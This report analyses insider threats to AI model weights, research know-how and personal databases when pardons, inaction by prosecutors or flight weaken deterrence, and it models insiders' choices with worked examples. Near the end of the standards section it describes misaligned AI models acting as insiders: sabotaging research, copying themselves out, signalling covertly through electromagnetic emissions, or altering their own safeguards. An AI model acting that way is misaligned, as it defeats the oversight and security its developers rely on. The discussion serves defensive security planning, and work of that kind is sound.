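# Insider risk to AI systems and sensitive data when legal deterrence is weakened

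## Insiders, what they can take, and what prosecution is meant to do

Insider risk is the danger that someone trusted with access to an organisation's systems, data or premises will use it to do harm. At a company that develops artificial intelligence, these insiders are engineers, researchers and contractors who need access to do their jobs. At a government agency, they are officials and contractors who can look up records on much of the population. Organisations guard against insiders partly with technical barriers and partly with the threat of criminal punishment, since an engineer who copies secret files knows they may go to prison. That threat depends on investigators pursuing the case and prosecutors bringing charges, and in the United States a president can pardon the offence. An insider who expects to avoid investigation or charges, expects a pardon, or has a safe country to go to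 has less to fear from the law but still has the same access to the files.

### What an insider can take

A language model is a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training by running the model over huge amounts of text and correcting it. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage rules. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want the weights above all else because they hold the result of all the computing, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand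 tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, though the weights may reveal it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked and could not be recovered, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Model weights are large files. For example, the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, contain 2.8 trillion numbers and take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Sending a file of that size at one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. RAND correctly notes that such a large transfer is easier to notice or block, which helps the defender. But the file also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so its size offers no protection unless somebody has restricted the ports and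 the network.

Training data (the text, images and other material from which a model learns) can be even larger. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. It is usually a less tempting target because much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, which competitors can also use. The exceptions are data that nobody else can get, such as examples a company paid experts to write, or its customers' conversations. Stealing those conversations also harms the customers.

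*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines research know-how as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, such as how to arrange a model, clean its data, train it or make it cheap to run. According to the study, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Know-how can fill tens of thousands of lines of code or fit in a few sentences, and the study finds no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The recipient of stolen know-how still needs computers, data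 and skilled engineers to turn it into a model. However, a better training method improves every model the recipient builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide only a single model that becomes outdated.

Large personal databases hold records on identifiable people, such as tax, benefit, health or employment files, or a company's customer accounts. These records are useful for fraud, blackmail, surveillance and political targeting. Victims cannot change their birth date or medical history as they would a stolen password. The databases can also be small. A name, birth date, identity number and address take perhaps 200 bytes, so such records on 300 million people come to about 60 gigabytes, roughly 4% of the size of Kimi K3's weights.

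### Who counts as an insider

Definitions of "insider" differ on whether the person must have done something wrong. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Britain's national authority on personnel security switched from the narrow sense to the broad one in 2023. The broad sense suits a discussion of deterrence better, because deterrence is aimed at people who have not yet done anything. Here, an insider is a person with current or recent authorised access who can use it to harm the organisation or the people whose data it holds.

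That takes in contractors and staff who have just left. It also takes in the careless, and CISA's examples include losing a storage device and sending a document to the wrong address. Fear of prison does little to prevent honest mistakes, so a change in that fear matters chiefly for deliberate acts. Four of these matter for AI systems and personal data:

- Theft is copying an asset for the insider's own benefit or somebody else's, as when an engineer takes designs to a competitor.
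- Leaking is passing it to the public, or to anyone else with no right to it, whether or not the leaker gains.
- Tampering changes the asset where it sits. An insider might alter training data so that a model misbehaves, or delete records.
- Misuse of access leaves the asset in place and intact but puts it to a forbidden purpose, as when an official looks up a former spouse.

A cap on outgoing traffic may stop an engineer from removing terabytes of weights, but it will not stop an official from reading one file on a screen. Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders with the greatest potential to do harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. That party may also be able to shelter them afterwards.

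### How prosecution is supposed to help

The main purpose of prosecution is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making people expect punishment for it. A calculating insider should weigh the expected sanction, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A ten-year sentence with a 5% chance of conviction therefore weighs the same as a certain six months. Prison also removes the offender, though an employer can achieve much of that by closing an account. The powers of a criminal investigation are harder to replace. A company can read its own logs and question its own staff, but it cannot search an engineer's home, seize a personal laptop or stop someone at an airport, as federal agents with a warrant can.

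Four kinds of federal offence cover most of the ground:

- Trade secret theft is taking, for the benefit of someone other than the owner, information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.
- Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government.
- Computer fraud is entering a computer without authorisation, or obtaining information from parts of it that one's authorisation does not reach; since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it does not include misusing files that one was entitled to open.
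- Misuse of government records includes stealing them and, under the Privacy Act, wilfully disclosing protected personal records to someone with no right to them, which is only a misdemeanour.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how far below the maximum an actual sentence can be. Ding copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he was discussing a post as technology chief at one Chinese company and founding another. The documents contained know-how, and the charges did not concern model weights. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out the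 espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The trade secret counts survived, with a theoretical maximum of seventy years, ten for each count. Ding received one year less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department announced that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile detection from a Californian company, got 46 months after pleading guilty to a single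 count. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but Ding's suggests that the expected sanction for taking AI secrets can be modest even when investigators and prosecutors do everything asked of them.

Punishment also comes after the theft, and nobody can recall weights once copies are circulating. A conviction may therefore protect the next model but not the stolen one. This is a reason to use preventive controls, which make a forbidden act impossible or much harder. RAND's recommendations include reducing the number of people who are allowed to access the weights and physically limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold them and the outside world. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, removing Kimi K3's weights would take 156 days and removing the 60-gigabyte personal database would take six. The limit would hardly delay the removal of a few thousand pages of documents.

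A detective control, such as logging, reveals an act so that someone can respond. Such controls and the law depend on each other. If nobody outside the company will act on what the log reveals, the company can still dismiss the person responsible, but dismissal may not deter an engineer who has already accepted another job.

### Four ways the threat can weaken

Deterrence can weaken even when the laws stay the same, for example when an insider expects a pardon. That expectation depends on a real or imagined tie to the person who can grant one, so it mainly concerns officials and political allies. Nixon (2026), in *The Pardon Power as a Potential Tool of Executive Control*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers a president willing to pardon large parts of an administration, as President Trump has reportedly promised to do. The criminal laws that could in effect cease to apply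 to those officials include the ones on disclosing classified information, falsifying records and obstructing congressional proceedings. Nixon adds that a private promise gives the president a hold over the person who relies on it. An official who has already acted in expectation of a pardon cannot easily refuse the president's next request, because the president may then withhold the pardon.

Prosecutors may also decline to act. They have wide discretion over whom to charge, and a company that has lost its secrets cannot make them bring a case. A careful insider would see this as less secure protection than a pardon, because prosecutors can change their position. The time limit for charging most federal crimes is five years, longer than a presidential term, so a new administration can often still prosecute.

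Deterrence can also weaken when investigators move to other work, even if nobody means to favour the insider. An agency that reassigns its computer-crime specialists lowers the chance of conviction for every thief, including those without political friends, and leaves companies without searches and seizures that they cannot carry out themselves. Staffing changes are harder to see from outside than a pardon, so they may influence fewer potential thieves beforehand, but they still make the crime easier to get away with.

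Insiders can escape prosecution by fleeing to another country, even when law enforcement at home does its job. Quartz reported that Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer whom prosecutors accuse of taking source code from the company's self-driving car project, left San Francisco for mainland China hours after a search by law enforcement. He faces six counts of trade secret theft or attempted theft, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Xiaolang Zhang, who also worked on Apple's car project and allegedly moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's computer, tried to leave for China too but did not get away. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reported that he pleaded guilty.

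### What a presidential pardon covers

The US Constitution lets the president pardon federal crimes, except in cases of impeachment. A pardon forgives the offence, while a commutation only shortens the sentence, and both are forms of clemency. The president can grant a pardon after a conviction, during a case or before any charge, when it is called a preemptive pardon. President Biden issued several preemptive pardons to political allies he thought the next administration might prosecute. Even a preemptive pardon covers only acts already committed, so a president cannot license a future crime. But a president can promise to pardon it afterwards, and an insider who believes the promise may see little difference.

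The presidential pardon power does not cover state crimes. If an engineer in California copies a company's files and receives a federal pardon, state prosecutors can still bring charges for any violation of California law, and the company can still sue for its losses. Nixon makes a similar point about officials, who would still face civil and administrative penalties, but regards these as often weak compared with criminal ones. Courts have had to settle some questions about the limits of the pardon power, but it is not in doubt that the power covers only federal crimes.

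### Whistleblowers are a separate matter

The threat of prosecution should not deter whistleblowers who report wrongdoing by disclosing an organisation's secrets through lawful channels, such as an inspector general or a regulator. US law gives them some protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against most federal employees for lawful disclosures, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who posts the same files on the internet has leaked them, whatever the motive, and generally loses the trade-secret protection.

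Weak deterrence and weak whistleblower protection can occur together, but fixing one may make the other worse. Suppose an official who is confident of a pardon copies a database of personal information, and a colleague sees it. Harsher penalties for anyone who discloses agency information would not deter the official, but they might well keep the colleague, who could be the only witness, from reporting it.

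## What published security standards assume about insiders

The published standards for AI security rely on insiders' fear of prison less than one might expect. This matters because a believable promise of a pardon would undo much of any security that depended on that fear. The standards rely on it explicitly in places, but the most important protections for model weights should also stop an insider who doesn't fear punishment. Research know-how is harder to secure, so companies protect it more through agreements, vetting and warnings, which are less effective when nobody expects to be punished.

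### RAND's five security levels

Most current documents build on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, government specialists and two experts on insider threats. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls "attack vectors", and ranks attackers in five classes by skill, money, staff and existing access. The lowest class is roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. The highest is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The report describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class, and lists the measures a company would probably need at each level.

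Insiders belong to the third class, with criminal syndicates and corporate spies. RAND grouped them because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the measures differ. An insider has less money and expertise than a syndicate but may already be a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems. SL1 and SL2 offer only general precautions, such as giving employees no more access than they need and logging what they do with the weights. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

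SL3 is the first level aimed at insiders, and most of its measures restrict what employees can do. Researchers are not allowed to read the weights directly. They must use software that the security team has approved, a server that strictly limits how much data can leave, or a room with no outside connections. As a rough guide, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 copy the weights. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The company also checks everyone's background and rescreens people with access to the weights every six months.

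At the same level, RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees". It also suggests warning them that the company will "aggressively prosecute" tampering, and having them sign a statement about the consequences of a breach. The threat of prosecution deters employees only to the extent that they believe a prosecutor will take the case.

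SL4 relies more on hardware. Cables or other equipment around the weights limit the data that can leave in a year to about 5% of the weights' size. Changes to the software that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that colleagues can spot and block a malicious one. Guards and locks prevent one person, or even two, from reaching the machines without further approval. Staff with direct access go through a reliability programme like the one for people who handle US nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody works on the system alone, and the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside tamperproof devices that can run the model but not output its weights.

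The experts disagreed about some of the measures that would best withstand an insider undeterred by the law. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a chip, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for this use.

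RAND also thought SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time. Best practice at leading AI companies still falls short of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### What newer documents add

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into draft requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and adds them to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

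The weights are stored in "Weight Enclaves", closed-off parts of a network with no outside connection. Employees cannot program interactively inside an enclave, and only tested and signed code runs there. Physical limits on bandwidth should prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". At least two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

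Thiergart and colleagues also sort staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest two sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. People at the third level must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth must also give notice of travel. People at the fifth, who look after the weights, also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND recommends at SL3, though the new standard also calls for intensive monitoring at the highest level.

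For background checks, the draft uses a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US security clearance application form. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, but lying on a company's version generally is not. Companies also lack the government's access to records. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and give this as a reason to require two people to approve operations on the weights. They leave open whether companies need the government's help.

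A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and it mentions "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Government vetting would probably improve the detection of foreign agents. It seems less useful against an insider protected by the same government, and a company might find it awkward to reject someone the government had cleared.

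The AI companies' own commitments are less detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety framework, which includes "internal employees" among the attackers its ASL-3 security standard should resist. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic requires for models above certain capability levels. The paper criticises the company for setting no numerical threshold for judging whether the protections suffice. Several developers have also promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people who need it for their jobs, and to run insider-threat detection programmes, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). These promises concern access and detection rather than punishment.

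A commitment to protect against insiders may not cover the most sophisticated ones. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory that limits outgoing data from employees' devices, requires several people to approve access to the most sensitive assets, and monitors for unusual behaviour. Its security is "designed to resist non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders", and its threat model excludes sophisticated insiders. These controls could still stop a politically protected insider with ordinary skills, since political protection does not add technical ability, but they offer much less assurance against a senior engineer who knows how the safeguards work.

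### Measures that prevent, reveal or frighten

The standards group their measures by subject, such as hardware, staff or networks. Sorting these measures by how they affect an insider shows more clearly what an expected pardon would change.

| How the measure works | Examples | If the insider expects no criminal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents the act | Limits on outgoing data, isolated networks, multi-party authorisation, confidential computing, short access lists | It still works, unless the people who must approve the act cooperate |
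| It reveals the act | Access logs, alerts about unusual behaviour, decoy files, reports by colleagues | It still reveals the act, and the company can close accounts, but prosecution may not follow |
| It works mainly through fear | Confidentiality agreements, warnings of prosecution, notices about monitoring, vetting that relies on past convictions | It weakens most, though the insider may still fear dismissal or a lawsuit |

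Under this classification, the higher security levels for model weights consist mostly of preventive controls, backed by detective ones. A company at SL4 that removed every warning and confidentiality agreement would still have most of its protection. A company that did the same at SL2 would have little left that could stop a determined insider, because the main preventive controls against employees begin at SL3.

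Vetting helps prevent insider incidents by keeping some risky people away from the weights, but a criminal records check can find only what earlier prosecutors pursued. If they declined a case, or a president pardoned the person before any charge, there is no conviction to find. Interviews with former colleagues may reveal more, and Thiergart et al. require verified interviews with applicants and their referees for the two highest sensitivity levels.

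Multi-party authorisation also depends partly on fear of prosecution. Software can require a second approval, but the second person must be willing to refuse. They may refuse out of loyalty, professional pride or fear of being prosecuted as an accomplice, and a promise of pardons for the whole team would remove that fear. NIST's catalogue recommends rotating approvers to make collusion harder, but rotation would help less if everyone in the pool answered to the same political patron.

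Detective controls work only if someone receives the alarm. At SL4, RAND wants employees to know how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. This is a sensible safeguard against a corrupt executive, but it would not help much if federal law enforcement also protected the executive.

Fear of prosecution can also help the people who recruit insiders. RAND describes how a recruiter might persuade an employee to copy one apparently harmless file, then threaten to report the employee unless they continue. An employee who does not fear prosecution is harder to blackmail this way. This benefit is probably small compared with the loss of deterrence, since the same recruiter could offer money or appeal to the employee's beliefs.

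AI models are also insiders, and the threat of prison cannot deter them. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as "a distinct form of insider threat" because they might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. The draft has no measures specifically for them, on the grounds that defences against hostile states largely overlap with what is needed. It does confine experiments that models run to restricted environments outside the Weight Enclaves. According to the draft, an advanced model might also be able to communicate covertly through a machine's electromagnetic emissions, which shielding would block. The danger also arises in ordinary work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a laboratory where coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and are technically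 capable of trying to change it. Measures against such a model have to restrict what it can do or detect what it has done. If the company applies the same restrictions to its employees' accounts, they should also work against a person who expects a pardon.

### Political protection is missing from the threat models

Neither RAND's 2024 report nor the SL5 standard lists an expected pardon or a friendly prosecutor among the conditions a company should plan for. The closest language is in RAND's definitions of the two strongest classes of attacker, which have "access to state resources such as legal cover". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these definitions in their 2026 report on know-how. In both reports, legal cover is something a state gives its own operation. The definition of the third class, where insiders belong, does not include it.

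A politically protected employee therefore fits none of the five classes well. They may have an ordinary insider's skills and budget, but also one advantage that the framework attributes only to intelligence agencies. RAND tells readers to choose the class that fits best and adjust their defences where the threat differs. For a protected insider, a company could reasonably keep SL3's restrictions on access, not rely on its warnings about prosecution, and add the SL4 measures that limit what even trusted staff can remove. It would need SL4's defences against the most advanced hacking only if a foreign state was also involved.

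RAND says that its analysis mostly concerns foreign states stealing weights in secret, and that companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home "will have a significantly harder time securing their weights than our discussion implies". This warning is about operations by the state, but the same reasoning applies to employees whom the state later forgives, because the recommended measures generally treat the company's own government as an ally that will investigate a breach.

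The list of attack vectors does include some exceptions. One is military takeover, and RAND gives the example of soldiers who broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. Another is access that the company's leaders secretly approve. The list has no separate entry for a protected insider, which is a less dramatic case than either.

Estimates of how likely attacks are to succeed may also include assumptions about punishment. RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. For bribing or otherwise winning over an employee, the score was at most 20% for the two weakest classes, 60 to 80% for the third and fourth, and over 80% for the strongest. The definition of success includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead given "the costs, risk, and capacity requirements involved". An employee considering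 a bribe also weighs the risk of prison. Because the scores do not separate out the effect of legal risk, we cannot tell how much they would rise if that risk fell, although those already over 80% could not rise much.

The insider provisions relevant to large government databases come from NIST's catalogue rather than from the AI standards. Under the text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, the head of a department or agency appoints a senior official to run its insider threat programme. This works well against a clerk who sells records, but much less well if the agency head brought the insider in, because the official who should investigate answers to the agency head.

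### Why know-how depends more on deterrence

Even very strict limits on outgoing data protect know-how far less well than they protect weights. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, an insider would need about 445 years to remove Kimi K3's weights, but only about 15 hours to remove 2,000 pages of plain text, assuming three kilobytes a page.

Know-how is also in more places, including code, design documents, slides, chat messages and people's heads, and many employees need it to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to know-how. These include drawing information out of employees in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from people who have left. Experts thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees. Closing a former employee's account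 does not remove what they learned, so the company must rely on their loyalty or fear of the consequences.

The main preventive measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. This works whether or not an insider fears prison. It has drawbacks, though, because researchers often make progress by combining each other's ideas, and each must still understand their own part. It can also fail if the company's own software exposes information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show employees information from projects they have no permission to see.

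Companies can add restrictions, but these quickly become intrusive. The report describes five security levels for know-how, which parallel those for weights. The third introduces formal insider threat programmes, and the fourth and fifth may involve isolated buildings, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company that thinks its weights are the likelier target might reasonably protect them at the fourth level and its know-how at the second, which is below the level that introduces insider threat programmes.

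The remaining measures are largely those in the third row of the table: confidentiality agreements, restrictions after employment and the threat of a trade secret case. They matter mostly for an engineer who knows that a technique is secret and is deciding whether to take it to a competitor. They do less to prevent careless talk, which was one of the experts' main worries.

Even for that engineer, the threat of prosecution may be fairly weak. A stolen training method may leave no obvious mark on the finished model, so the company may never learn that a competitor is using it. Competitors also discover some techniques independently, so similar methods are not proof of theft. An insider who already expects to escape detection gains little from the promise of a pardon. The promise matters more to someone who copies documents from a monitored system, because investigators may be able to identify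 them from the logs, and prosecution is then the main thing left to fear.

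## How an expected pardon changes an insider's choice

How much a promised pardon matters depends on what else the insider stands to gain and lose. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 model, which later appeared as a book chapter, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In it, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort on something else. Becker thought criminals had much the same motives as everyone else but faced different costs and benefits. The model predicts fewer offences when conviction is more likely, punishment is harsher or lawful work pays better.

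A pardon lowers the chance that a guilty person actually suffers the punishment. With that added, an insider acts when

*p* × *B* > *d* × [(1 − *q*) × *c* × *S* + *L*] + *N*

The left side is what the insider expects to gain and the right side is what they expect to lose:

- *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *B* is what success is worth to the insider.
- *d* is the chance that someone detects the act and identifies the insider.
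- *c* is the chance of conviction after detection, and *S* is the cost of the punishment to the insider.
- *q* is the chance of a pardon.
- *L* is the civil and career losses that follow detection, which a pardon does not remove.
- *N* is the moral cost, meaning how much it bothers the insider to do something wrong even if nobody finds out.

Becker expressed the cost of prison in dollars by adding the earnings a prisoner gives up to the value they place on their lost freedom, so prison costs well-paid people more. A researcher who earns $1 million a year and values a year of freedom at $1 million would count two and a half years in prison as a loss of about $5 million.

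### A worked example

Suppose this researcher has no moral objection to selling secret files, can sell them for $2 million, and is sure of getting them out. They see a 50% chance that the company will catch them and, if it does, an 80% chance of conviction. Being caught would cost them $1 million in damages and lost career prospects, and conviction would cost another $5 million. Without a pardon, being caught would therefore cost them $5 million on average (80% of $5 million, plus $1 million). Since the chance of being caught is 50%, their expected loss is $2.5 million. This is more than they would earn from the sale, so they don't take the files.

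A 25% chance of a pardon brings the expected loss down to $2 million, which is the break-even point. Above that, the theft pays.

| Chance of a pardon | Average loss after detection | Expected loss at a 50% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 million | $2.5 million | Above 40% |
| 25% | $4 million | $2 million | Above 50% |
| 50% | $3 million | $1.5 million | Above 67% |
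| 75% | $2 million | $1 million | Even certain detection only breaks even |
| 100% | $1 million | $0.5 million | No chance is high enough |

If the pardon is certain, the researcher loses only $1 million even when sure to be caught, which is half of what they gain. At the original 50% chance of detection, they would hold back only if their civil and career losses rose above $4 million or their chance of success fell below 25%. A friendly prosecutor has a similar effect, since cutting the chance of conviction from 80% to 60% changes the calculation as much as a 25% chance of a pardon.

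The numbers in this example are invented, and changing them can change the answer. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, received a sentence one day short of a year, which our researcher would count as a loss of about $2 million. If the researcher expects a similar sentence, their expected loss is only $1.3 million even with no chance of a pardon, so they would take the files anyway and the prospect of a pardon would not change their choice. Someone who dreads prison twice as much as the researcher in the example would need a chance of a pardon above 62.5% before taking the files.

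### Detection loses value, but prevention keeps it

Each percentage point that the company adds to the chance of detection raises the researcher's expected loss by $50,000 without a pardon, but by only $10,000 if a pardon is certain. Each percentage point that it takes off the chance of success lowers the expected gain by $20,000 either way. A company that expects its insiders to escape punishment should therefore spend relatively more on barriers and less on logs, unless the barriers are much more expensive.

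Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, reaches the same conclusion about law in general. Punishment works poorly if the authorities are unlikely to apply it or cannot make it severe enough, and prevention then becomes more attractive. In Shavell's example, if it is hard to catch people who pollute a reservoir, the best policy may be to fence it off.

Prevention can also be too expensive. Shavell points out that society could stop bad driving by putting a police officer in every car, but it fines bad drivers instead. Protecting model weights is more like protecting the reservoir, while protecting research know-how is more like preventing bad driving.

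Detection still has some value when no punishment follows, because it lets a company stop the next attempt. Suppose an insider has a 20% chance of getting past a barrier. If they can make five independent attempts, their chance of succeeding at least once is 67%. An insider who expects no punishment for failing has little reason to stop. The company can prevent further attempts by closing their account after the first, but only if it notices that attempt and is free to act.

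### Losses that a pardon leaves in place

Civil and career losses would have to be very large to replace the threat of prison. In the example, they would have to rise from $1 million to over $4 million. A court can award that much, but many insiders would have too little money for the award to deter them. The patron who offers a pardon might also offer a job, which would reduce the career losses.

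State prosecution could restore some of the lost deterrence. If a state conviction would hurt our researcher as much as a federal one, and their other losses stayed at $1 million, the chance of conviction after detection would need to exceed 60% to deter them. That would be hard for state prosecutors to achieve, since they would have to build the case without much federal help.

A pardon can also make some investigations easier. Bowman (2021), in *Presidential Pardons and the Problem of Impunity*, explains that people can normally refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them, but a pardon effectively ends that right for the offences it covers. Congress or a civil court could then more easily make the insider testify, including about whoever gave the orders. This may not trouble an insider who acted alone, but it could worry the president more, and give the president a reason to promise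 a pardon rather than issue one.

### An unissued pardon gives the president leverage

The formula leaves out the hold that a promised pardon gives the president over an official. Nixon shows how even a well-intentioned official could end up in that position. The president asks an official to do something both consider right and lawful, although the law is ambiguous and a later prosecutor might disagree. The president offers a pardon to settle the matter, and the official goes ahead. But the president will not issue the pardon publicly until the end of the term, and meanwhile asks for something the official finds more objectionable. The official could lose the pardon even by resigning quietly, assuming it ever existed.

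Suppose, as in the worked example, that without a pardon the official would face a 40% chance of a punishment worth $5 million for the first act. Losing the promise would then cost them $2 million on average. To keep it, they would agree to a second act that they would normally refuse, as long as they minded it less than losing $2 million and the promise covered it too. If the second act carried the same legal risk as the first, losing the promise would then cost them $4 million on average, which would make a third request even harder to refuse.

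This argument depends on the difference between a promised pardon and an issued one. Balkinization's *Pardon as Contract* (2026) calls an accepted pardon a commitment device, because the president cannot take it back and the Justice Department cannot reopen the matter. The essay proposes one for Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, without suggesting that he broke the law. The Justice Department had dropped a criminal investigation of Powell in April 2026, but within two weeks the US attorney in Washington indicated that she was willing to pursue it again. The pardon would be conditional on Powell's resignation as a governor, which the essay admits could normalise "a kind of presidential extortion". A president who can attach conditions to a pardon may therefore keep leverage after issuing it. But the conditions cannot require an illegal act, so they could not force an official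 to steal more data.

Some evidence suggests that presidents lose leverage over people once they pardon them. In December 2025, President Trump pardoned Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman facing bribery charges. When Cuellar declined to switch parties, Trump attacked him for a "lack of LOYALTY", according to *Inside the Pardon Playbook*, a critical analysis by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center. By then, Trump could no longer have Cuellar prosecuted for the same conduct.

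Even an announced pardon may be revocable until the recipient has it. Bowman describes how President George W. Bush announced a pardon for Isaac Toussie, who had committed mortgage fraud, on 23 December 2008. The press reported that Toussie's father had given about $30,000 to Republicans, and the White House stopped delivery the next day. At least one scholar thought the pardon was already valid, but no court decided the question.

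An official could ask for a signed pardon and keep it secret until it was needed. Bowman is not convinced that the Constitution forbids this, though others disagree. A secret pardon would protect the official if the president later had a change of heart, and a security team could not know that a colleague was already protected from prosecution.

Nixon also recognises a good reason for promising pardons. Officials who fear that the next administration will prosecute them out of revenge may refuse to do lawful things, and a pardon would reassure them. I think this argument is much stronger for a policy decision in a legal grey area than for copying a database to a personal drive.

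### Protection for loyal insiders

The chance of a pardon also varies greatly among insiders. *The Economics of Presidential Pardons and Commutations* (Landes and Posner, 2009) models presidents as weighing a pardon's political benefits against its political drawbacks. An engineer with no political connections offers a president few benefits, so their chance is probably close to zero. A loyal official who did what the president wanted has a much better chance.

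The US Justice Department's Office of the Pardon Attorney reviews clemency applications and looks for signs such as remorse and rehabilitation. This review should make clemency depend less on connections, but the president can ignore it. The office appears to have reviewed and recommended clemency for only 23 of the 238 people who publicly received it in Trump's first term, according to figures Bowman cites. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) allege that donors and well-connected lobbyists now obtain pardons outside the office. The allegation comes from the president's political opponents, but believing it could affect insiders' choices whether or not it is true.

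If pardons are for sale, an insider can use the proceeds of a theft to buy one. Suppose our researcher could reliably buy a pardon for $500,000 after a conviction. Their expected loss would fall from $2.5 million to $700,000, well below the $2 million gain. Longer sentences might not deter the researcher, who would still pay only the price of the pardon. *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) describes a similar problem when offenders bribe law enforcement agents. A bribe costs less than the punishment it replaces, and the state may be unable to make up the difference by raising the punishment.

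When pardons protect only some people, deterrence can be strong on average while a few people face almost none. A company might correctly tell its staff that prosecutors still bring trade secret cases, but the warning would mean little to an employee with a powerful friend. Insiders can also try to improve their chances of a pardon by showing loyalty. *Trump Renews Talks of Pardoning White House Staff* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes a report that White House lawyers were considering preemptive pardons for lower-level officials. A pardon for all junior staff seemed unlikely, but the lawyers had discussed broader protection for people working on immigration, trade and military matters. An official who believed the report would have a reason to work on the president's priorities rather than, say, an unrelated benefits database.

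### Pardons at the end of a term

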